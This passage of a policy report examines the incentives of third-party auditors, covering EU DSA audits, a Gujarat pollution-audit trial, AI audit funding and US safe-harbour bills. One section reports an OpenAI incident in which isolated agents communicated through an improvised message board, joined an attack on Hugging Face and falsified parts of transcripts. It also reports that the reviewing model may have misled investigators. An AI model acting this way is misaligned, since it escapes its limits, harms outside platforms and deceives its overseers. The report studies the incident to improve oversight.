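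FTI Consulting ignored that advice and found that X, formerly Twitter, had failed to manage these risks properly. X rejected the recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. KPMG's analysis records no negative opinion on any individual obligation for X in 2025. Part of the apparent improvement across platforms may therefore reflect X's change of auditor. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in their reputation.

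Other critics focus on method. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the audits for unjustified gaps and the auditors for their reluctance to interpret the law. The Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms label influencers' advertising and finds that auditors passed all eight, although they understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

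Auditors sometimes find against the companies that choose them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI, Pornhub's auditor, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. However, the law does not stop Pornhub from replacing FTI, as X did.

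These audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT must meet the extra duties by the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The European Union also starts with DSA risk assessments and audits when it examines AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Unless the Commission tells auditors what a good risk assessment looks like, ChatGPT's auditor may also check only paperwork.

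### The case for and against authorised private certifiers

Supporters of the European model could argue that officials can supervise 50 certifiers much more closely than thousands of products. Authorisation also gives a certifier more to lose. In the California section's example, with $5 million in profits at stake, the chance of removal had to exceed 24% to deter leniency. A notified body with hundreds of clients might have $50 million at stake, which would cut the required chance to 2.4%.

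That threat works only if officials are willing to carry it out, and a shortage of certifiers makes them less willing. In late 2022, roughly 35 notified bodies shared the 8,120 applications for medical devices, an average of more than 200 each. Removing one would have left many manufacturers looking for another. A government that wants to discipline certifiers therefore needs spare capacity, and should start authorising certifiers well before it makes their certificates compulsory.

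Another weakness is that a certifier can seek approval in the most permissive country and then sell certificates across the EU. Other countries can object, but they may know little about the applicant beyond its paperwork. Under the 2017 medical device regulation, experts from the Commission and other member states help assess each applicant. The AI Act's own procedure has no such joint assessments, and adding them for biometrics would be a modest expense because few certifiers are likely to apply.

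The possibility of lawsuits gives patients some protection that the July text of the FRONTIER Act would largely remove. The DSA audits suggest that fear of liability can also make auditors say less. This is a smaller problem for notified bodies, because they must grant or refuse a certificate and cannot satisfy a client by withholding an opinion.

Critics of private certification prefer public examiners, and the EU has moved slightly in that direction. The preamble to the 2026 amendment makes the Commission responsible for checking AI systems before sale if they need an outside assessment and its AI Office supervises them. These include many systems built by the company that developed the underlying general-purpose model. Public examiners would still have to compete with industry for scarce specialists, and an understaffed office could create a backlog, just as a shortage of notified bodies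 did. But the Commission could refuse a certificate without fear of losing the company's business.

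## Gujarat: an experiment in who chooses and pays the auditor

After FTI Consulting found against X, X hired a different auditor, as EU law allows. Four economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can't choose their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial, which covered 473 factories. The economists knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

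### How the ordinary system failed

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured pollution in wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules looked strict. Each four-person team needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

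But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and inventing results. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow them up, but lost.

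### What changed for half the plants

The trial covered plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. By random draw, 233 came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed under the old ones. For the first group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
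- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the last quarter $700.

Checking 20% of readings is likely to catch an auditor who falsifies many of them. If each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of a check, an auditor who falsifies one visit will escape 80% of the time, but one who falsifies ten will escape only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

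### Reports became more honest and pollution fell

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of ordinary plants, without telling the auditors there. The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, where they looked legal without attracting attention. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range.

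The pattern held across all pollutants:

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some cheating continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

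Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. Air pollution did not change measurably.

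The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found it above ten times the limit. Honest audits of AI developers will likewise change little unless someone acts on the results.

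The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believed the extreme readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

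### Which parts of the package mattered

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the repeat checks together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. There were too few plants to test each change alone.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and the colleges' checks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary plants. The bonus probably caused this, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction, so another change at the start of 2010 could have contributed. Auditors at ordinary plants also seemed to become more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their clients, which suggests that checks can help even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

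A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. Auditors received about $420 more per plant, but doing the work properly added about $520 to their costs. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package support each other. Without checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. A reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned, and even an assigned auditor might skip measurements if the fee were too low. California bans verifiers' fees that depend on the result, but companies there still choose their verifier, so the ban is only a small part of what Gujarat tried.

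### How much would carry over to AI

Random assignment would make an auditor's income depend less on pleasing the developer, but the effect would be smaller than in Gujarat. In the second year of that trial, 34 audit firms shared hundreds of plants, whereas frontier AI has about five developers and few organisations able to audit them. A developer could not dismiss a strict auditor, but it could win favour with every likely candidate by offering early access to models or the prospect of a job.

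Random checks are also less effective when each auditor does few audits. If an auditor carries out two AI audits a year and falsifies both, checking 20% of audits will miss both 64% of the time. To reduce that to 11%, the chance of missing all of ten falsified visits in Gujarat, someone would have to repeat about two-thirds of all audits. That would be expensive, but with so few developers it might mean only three or four extra audits a year.

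Finding auditors would be harder, because AI auditors are scarce, whereas Gujarat's auditors offered to take on more plants than the trial had available. A purely random draw could also send cybersecurity experts to assess biological risks. One solution is to draw the lead auditor at random and let it subcontract to specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors must invest heavily in understanding a client, which would suit audits of AI developers.

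Only some parts of an AI audit are hard to measure. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet as the auditor. Nobody has a comparable instrument for judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. Paying auditors to agree with the checker would encourage them to guess the checker's opinion. Tests of what a model can do are easier to repeat, because a developer can save the exact version the auditor tested and a second team can run the same tests on it months later. Pollution samples in Gujarat had to come from different days, so in this respect repeat checks could work better for AI.

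AI developers also have more to lose from letting in an auditor they did not choose. The auditor may see unreleased models and security weaknesses, and may work for competitors too. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by making auditors work on the developer's premises and equipment, but this gives the developer considerable control over the audit.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test on agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

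METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model access over six days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators needed AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They warned that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

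The credits were probably not OpenAI's main source of influence, because it also controlled much of the inquiry:

- **Dates.** OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training.
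- **Access.** The investigators could request data but not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms.

METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says so. It also disclosed that its investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to be hired again faced similar pressure, except that METR wanted future access rather than a fee.

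The inquiry was still valuable. OpenAI invited the team back twice to examine more data and gave it over a thousand unredacted transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Brundage and colleagues had reported in January that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received such reasoning. The team also published findings unflattering to OpenAI, including that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

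OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a third-party assessment. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted legislation if companies refused. This is a reasonable standard for serious incidents, since a crash inquiry would have little credibility if the airline could choose the inquiry's dates and edit its report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in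 more depth.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

A common fund could have paid for METR's computing, but OpenAI would still have controlled the dates, data and redactions. A fund for AI audits therefore needs to come with a legal right of access.

Anthropic (2026), in its June framework, combines public or pooled funding with access to developers' most capable models. Developers would also have to answer evaluators' reasonable questions, and evaluators could publish concerns about how a developer had treated them. If an evaluator had too little time or access for a proper evaluation, a government agency could seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem, which would give developers a strong reason to cooperate.

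Anthropic also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Of the AI proposals, this is the closest to Gujarat's reform. A licensing system, which the framework recommends exploring, could exclude incompetent evaluators before any are assigned. The proposal's main weakness is that it would base ratings on "rigor of public reasoning". A well-argued report can still be wrong, so the agency should also base its ratings on repeat tests.

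A fund need not cost developers much. A levy of 0.025% on a developer with $20 billion in annual sales would raise $5 million, roughly the yearly cost of a thorough, continuous audit. The law should set the rate, because if the industry ran the fund, it could punish strict auditors by cutting the budget. The fund should also pay for computing at commercial rates, which would make auditors less dependent on developers' goodwill and give them a reason to monitor their usage. The Stack's *How a vibe coded app let hackers use 600k worth of AI* reports that METR failed to notice outsiders using one of its accounts because its access to the models was free.

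Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and business customers in high-risk sectors. They think insurers deserve particular attention because insurers lose money if they misjudge risk. Some evidence from finance suggests that the payer matters. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

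But an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond those it covers. If its policy pays at most $100 million and a catastrophe causes $1 billion in damage, the insurer does not bear the other $900 million. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for audits of everyday failures than of catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, but they want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

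### Who checks the auditors

American accounting has a system similar to Gujarat's repeat checks. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar overseer for AI auditors. Governments would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than the civil service to recruit specialists. Several governments could appoint its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing, so that no one government or industry controls it. It might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

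However, Congress left companies free to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The PCAOB's oversight therefore resembles Gujarat's repeat checks, but without random assignment of auditors or payment from a central pool. Duflo and colleagues expected checks alone to provide weak incentives, because a lenient auditor would still attract clients.

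PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about careless work and box-ticking that could miss systemic problems, according to Brundage and colleagues. Inspections may still have helped, even though poor audits have persisted through two decades of them. Audits might have been worse without inspections, and inspectors who concentrate on risky audits will find more faults than a random sample would contain. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare inspected auditors with similar uninspected ones, or the same auditors before and after inspections began. In Gujarat, auditors at ordinary plants apparently improved after a check, which is small, tentative evidence that inspection can help while clients still pay the auditor.

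Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings is a cheaper measure. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved under this requirement, and Illinois already applies it to AI audits.

An overseer for AI should select at least some of its inspections at random and publish how many audits fail inspection, so that outsiders can tell whether quality is improving. There are too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but governments could run one among companies that sell hiring tools or seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Some companies would keep their chosen auditors, some would have auditors assigned to them, and some would keep their chosen auditors but face repeat checks. With enough companies, the trial could separate the effects of changes that Duflo and colleagues had to test together.

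## Legal protection for developers who pass verification

Better auditors make a certificate more trustworthy, but companies still need a reason to apply for one. Since 2025, legislators in several American states have considered offering developers a safe harbour, which would give them some protection in court if their AI passes an independent check and later injures someone. This would cost taxpayers very little, but much of the money it saved developers would otherwise have gone to the people injured.

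### Four kinds of protection, applied to one injury

Suppose an AI health app tells Elena to double her dose of a blood thinner, and she suffers a haemorrhage that costs her $1 million. The app held a valid certificate covering the risk of dangerous medical advice. Two months after certification, one of the developer's engineers had noticed the fault and reported it in a message, but a manager postponed the repair, without meaning any harm.

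Under ordinary negligence law, Elena must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. California law bars the developer from arguing in its defence that the AI acted on its own (GovBuddy, *AB 316*, 2025). The two sides would therefore argue mainly about how careful the developer was.

With full immunity, the court would dismiss the case at once, however careless the developer had been, so the engineer's message would make no difference.

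An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if everything the claimant says is true, but the defendant has to raise and prove it. If the developer only has to prove that the app held a valid certificate on the day of the injury, it can do so easily, and Elena is hardly better off than under immunity. An exception for intentional misconduct would not help her, because the manager was careless, or at worst reckless.

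Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the developer was careful until Elena produces evidence that it was not. The engineer's message might be enough. Ordinary law is not very different, since it already requires her to prove carelessness. The presumption becomes a serious obstacle only if overcoming it requires unusually strong evidence. It may be irrelevant if Elena can sue over a defective product, since some such claims do not depend on how careful the maker was.

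If the audit is merely evidence, the jury hears about both the certificate and the message and decides how much weight to give each.

The table shows what each rule might be worth to the developer. The chances are invented, and the figures leave out lawyers' fees.

| Rule | Elena's chance of winning | Developer's expected payment | Saving from the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60% | $600,000 | None |
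| Immunity | 0% | $0 | $600,000 |
| Affirmative defence | 0% | $0 | $600,000 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 50% | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Audit as evidence | 55% | $550,000 | $50,000 |

The company in the first section's example would apply for a strict audit if a certificate became worth a little over $125,000 more. If it expects one claim like Elena's, immunity or an affirmative defence would easily add enough value, but the two weaker rules would not. A company that expected three such claims would apply under any of the four rules. But immunity also makes a lenient auditor more attractive, because it raises the extra value of a guaranteed pass from $1.2 million to $1.32 million.

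### What California's SB 813 offered in 2025

California's SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by Fathom, originally offered developers of certified AI something close to immunity. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the March 2025 version. Under that version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), the forerunners of IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

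Fathom hoped to become an MRO and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified, including itself. The bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one. Fathom is a non-profit that says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, but designation would still have given it authority under a law it had sponsored. A group of academics and civil society experts also backed the bill, arguing that legal clarity would help people trust and adopt AI.

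The committee's staff called the protection "near total immunity". In their example, a company runs self-driving cars on certified software, notices serious safety problems and keeps the cars on the road. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer. The staff also warned that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that knew of one might be treated as having caused harm intentionally and lose its protection.

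Consumer groups had similar objections. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute described an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. The drone's developer would have kept its legal protection even if the Attorney General had already taken steps to remove the MRO's designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and should not have to do so when the standard is bad.

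The bill also did little to prevent bad standards. The Attorney General could reject an MRO's plan but not change it, and each MRO would have audited its own independence from the industry. The committee's staff expected MROs to lower their standards as they competed for clients.

Industry groups also opposed the bill, although their members stood to gain from it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear and that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet preferred existing standards bodies and feared that MROs would exclude industry's views. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned against setting expectations too early about what rules should exist. Such expectations could hurt companies that stay out of a voluntary scheme, because a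 jury might take the lack of a certificate as a sign of carelessness.

### How the protection shrank

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The presumption would have protected developers but not the companies that use their AI. A claimant could have overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it, so Elena could probably have used the engineer's message. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate's Appropriations Committee then placed it on the suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision, and did not pass it until January 2026.

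Fathom used the delay to reconsider what developers would get for passing verification. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said in October that a refined version of the bill would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). When the bill reached the full Senate in January, a Senate floor analysis listed no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions. TechNet complained that the new version lacked "clear incentives". The criticism was fair, because a company would have paid for verification and received little in return beyond a better reputation.

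A much weaker form of protection appeared in July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded an amendment made in response to stakeholders. Under it, an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI had caused harm. The signed law has almost the same clause. It may save the parties a dispute over whether the jury can hear about the audit, and it stops a developer from arguing that the audit settles the claim. But if the Consumer Attorneys were right about what courts could already consider, the clause adds very little to a certificate's value.

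### Ohio, Minnesota, Connecticut and Virginia

Four other states have taken up the IVO model. Two of the proposals would give developers much stronger protection than California does.

| Proposal | Who would approve IVOs | Protection in an injury suit | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | Attorney General | Presumption against liability, very hard to rebut | In a House committee; no action shown after March 2026 |
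| Minnesota SF 4636 | Commissioner of Commerce | Presumption against liability, with no rule on rebutting it | Still in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Verification can be used as evidence | Law; runs from October 2027 to March 2031 |
| Virginia SB 384 | The state's IT agency, in the original bill | None | Reduced to a study, due 1 November 2026 |

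Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a court would presume that a defendant was not liable if a licensed IVO had verified its AI against the risk that caused the injury. To overcome that presumption, the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed one of six kinds of misconduct and that the misconduct caused the injury. The six kinds include recklessness, misleading the IVO and failing to tell it about a newly identified risk. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

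Elena could use the engineer's message to show that the developer had kept a new risk from the IVO. She would also have to show that reporting the risk would have prevented her injury, and the developer could reply that the IVO would not have acted in time. Without the message, she would probably lose even if the developer had clearly done too little testing, because ordinary carelessness is not on the list. If the bill cut her chance of winning to 25%, the certificate would save the developer $350,000, which is three and a half times what the presumption saves it in the table.

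The bill had three hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026). Fathom, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce all testified in favour, and the record lists no opposing witnesses. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few civil cases in the near term because the technology is so new.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) contains a similar presumption but does not specify what evidence would rebut it. Developers would not know how much protection verification gave them until courts decided. The bill was introduced on 23 March and went to the Senate's commerce committee the same day, and track.mn's *SF4636* (2026) records no later step.

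Connecticut passed its pilot twice in 2026. The first version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), lets a company use its verification as evidence in a private suit over injury or property damage, but only if the suit concerns a risk that the IVO had state approval to check. A company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It cannot use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. A second act repealed the pilot and replaced it with provisions that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls "substantially similar" in its analysis of the bill.

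The pilot can include up to five IVOs. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires the University of Connecticut to report on it by 31 January 2029. By then the pilot will have run for 16 months, long enough to show how many companies take part. But few injury suits will have reached a verdict, so the report is unlikely to show whether the evidence rule affects juries.

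As introduced, Virginia's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have licensed IVOs without giving the companies they verified any protection. Legislators amended it to require a study instead, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it into law in April. Under the resulting law, *Chapter 426*, the state's technology commission must examine how serious the risks are, whether they can be measured, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. If the commission favours a scheme, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The listed questions do not include protection from lawsuits. The Virginia General Assembly showed the report as pending in August, three months before it was due.

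### The argument for protecting certified developers

The case for protection starts from the idea that lawsuits exist partly to make companies careful. Nobody knows in advance what a court will consider reasonable care in building AI, and this uncertainty is expensive. A company that passes a demanding independent check has shown that it is careful, as the threat of lawsuits was meant to ensure, so it deserves some relief from that threat.

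If lawsuits do make companies careful, however, removing the threat should make them less careful. Suppose a certified developer discovers a fault with a 50% chance of causing a $1 million injury. A repair would cost $200,000 and prevent an expected $500,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile. Under ordinary law, with a 60% chance that the victim wins, the developer expects to pay $300,000 if it does nothing, so it makes the repair. With immunity, it expects to pay nothing and has no legal reason to make the repair. A developer concerned only with damages will make the repair if the victim's chance of winning is above 40%. That chance is above 40% under both of the weaker rules in the table, but it is 25% under Ohio's bill.

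Ohio's bill has some safeguards against this. A developer that finds a new risk must tell its IVO and make any correction the IVO requires, or it may lose its protection. The IVO's rules must also include continuing checks for new risks. These duties are useful, but a developer that does only the minimum checking will have fewer risks to report. The California committee's staff made the same point about SB 813, because they thought certified companies would do just enough to keep the certificate.

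Lawsuits are less effective at making companies careful when the companies can't pay the damages. A start-up with $200,000 in assets cannot pay $1 million in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit will influence it less than it should. Even a large developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. This is a good reason to require audits while still allowing lawsuits, but it does little to justify replacing lawsuits with audits.

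The claim about uncertainty is stronger. Two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same safety testing, and a developer may spend heavily on lawyers even if it wins. But a safe harbour creates new disputes, such as whether the certificate was still valid after an update and whether it covered the risk that caused the injury. The California Senate's appropriations staff predicted that even the weaker presumption could make cases more complex and might encourage some people to pursue claims they would otherwise have dropped.

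A certificate is good evidence of care only if the auditor was strict and the product has not changed much since. PIP and many of Gujarat's factories passed checks they should have failed. All the state proposals let developers choose their IVO. Ohio and Minnesota would revoke an IVO's licence if a product it had verified caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, which should discourage leniency. But the developer would keep its protection in the case that exposed the failure, because the presumption depends on whether the product was verified at the time of the injury.

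Even if certificates were reliable, certified companies might not need much protection. A company that took reasonable care should already win a negligence case. A safe harbour would lower its legal costs and protect it against a jury's mistakes. Strong protection is worth far more to a company that passed its audit and was careless afterwards, like the developer in Elena's case, even though such companies deserve it least.

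Immunity would also leave Elena, her health insurer or a public programme to bear the $1 million loss. A legislature could avoid this by making certified developers pay into a compensation fund, though the contributions would reduce the value of the reward.

### Rewards that leave victims' claims intact

Two of these states already reward good cybersecurity in a similar way. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses an affirmative defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework. A 2021 Connecticut law protects such businesses only from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. Neither law requires an outside certificate, so a business may have to prove in court that its programme was good enough.

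Connecticut's cybersecurity law would be a better model for AI than Ohio's HB 628. If certification protected a developer only from punitive damages, Elena could still recover her $1 million. The developer would avoid the least predictable part of a verdict, which supporters of a safe harbour have most reason to complain about. An exception for recklessness would keep the threat of punitive damages where it is most useful.

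Insurance could also reward certification without reducing what victims receive. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 a year for liability cover, and its insurer offers certified companies a 30% discount. That would save the developer $150,000, enough to persuade the company in the first section's example to apply. If the AI injures someone, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit, so it has a reason to find out which auditors are strict. It can compare claims across many certified products, whereas a jury sees one case at a time.

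Strong legal protection would weaken insurers' check on auditors. A developer with immunity would have little need for liability insurance, so insurers would have less reason to study the quality of its certificates. A state that hopes insurers will help supervise auditors should therefore leave most of developers' liability in place.

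## US health records: paying users to adopt certified systems

Paying users to adopt certified systems is a more direct reward than legal protection or cheaper insurance. Under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009, the US federal government paid hospitals and doctors about $38 billion to use certified software for patient records. Hospitals adopted the software quickly, but certification did not guarantee that different hospitals' systems could exchange records.

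### How the payments worked

Congress passed HITECH as part of that year's economic stimulus. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* and *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describe how the scheme tied a developer's certificate to its customers' income:

1. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set criteria for what records software had to do. Its health technology office, known as ONC, runs the certification programme.
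2. A developer declared that its product met the criteria, and an accredited certifier approved by HHS had it tested.
3. A hospital or doctor adopted the product and showed "meaningful use" of it. In the first stage, doctors had to meet 15 core objectives on recording and reporting clinical information. Later stages demanded more.
4. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, paid those who qualified. From 2015, clinicians who did not take part received less for treating patients.

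About 98% of hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*. Among eligible office-based providers, 60% took part and received $16.2 billion. Official adoption figures come from two editions of ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*:

| Year | Hospitals with electronic records | Office-based doctors with electronic records |
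|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2011 | 28% | 34% |
| 2021 | 96% | 78% |
| 2024 | Over 99% | 91% |

The early and late figures are not strictly comparable. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* notes that figures up to 2013 count any system with certain core functions, while later figures count only certified systems.

### How much of the growth the payments caused

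Hospitals might have bought the software anyway. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tested this in 2017 by using a gap in the law, which paid only short-term acute care hospitals. They compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, using the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017) gives the results, in percentage points of adoption per year:

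| | Before payments, 2008–10 | After payments began, 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Adoption sped up in both groups, but by about 7.9 percentage points a year more among eligible hospitals (7.8 using the table's rounded figures). Adler-Milstein and Jha attributed that difference to HITECH. *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, in Health Data Management, reports that the effect was particularly large at for-profit hospitals, and that Adler-Milstein took this as a sign that they had previously lacked a financial reason to invest.

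The study is good evidence that the payments mattered, but the size of the effect is less certain. Nobody assigned hospitals to the two groups at random, and eligible hospitals were already adopting faster. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so if adoption at eligible hospitals was about to speed up anyway, the estimate is too high. The estimate may also be too low if ineligible hospitals benefited from better products that the subsidy had encouraged. The 7.9 points probably also include the effect of payment cuts that hospitals knew were coming.

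The study also set a low bar for adoption. It counted a hospital as an adopter if ten basic functions, such as medication lists and laboratory reports, were fully working in at least one clinical unit.

Even if the estimate is right, much of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted without it. Over five years, adoption among eligible hospitals rose by about 71 percentage points (5 × 14.2), and HITECH caused about 40 of those points (5 × 7.9). The other 31 or so points of growth would have happened anyway, and some hospitals had electronic records before the payments began. At one point the government had paid $20.6 billion to 4,924 hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Meaningful Use Payments Total $34.7 Billion*. That is about $4.2 million per hospital paid, but about $10.6 million for each hospital that adopted because of the scheme.

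The $6.4 million difference was not all wasted. Hospitals that already had electronic records still had to use certified software in the required ways, and some presumably upgraded to do so. But some of the extra adopters would have bought electronic record systems within a few years anyway, so the government paid them only to adopt sooner.

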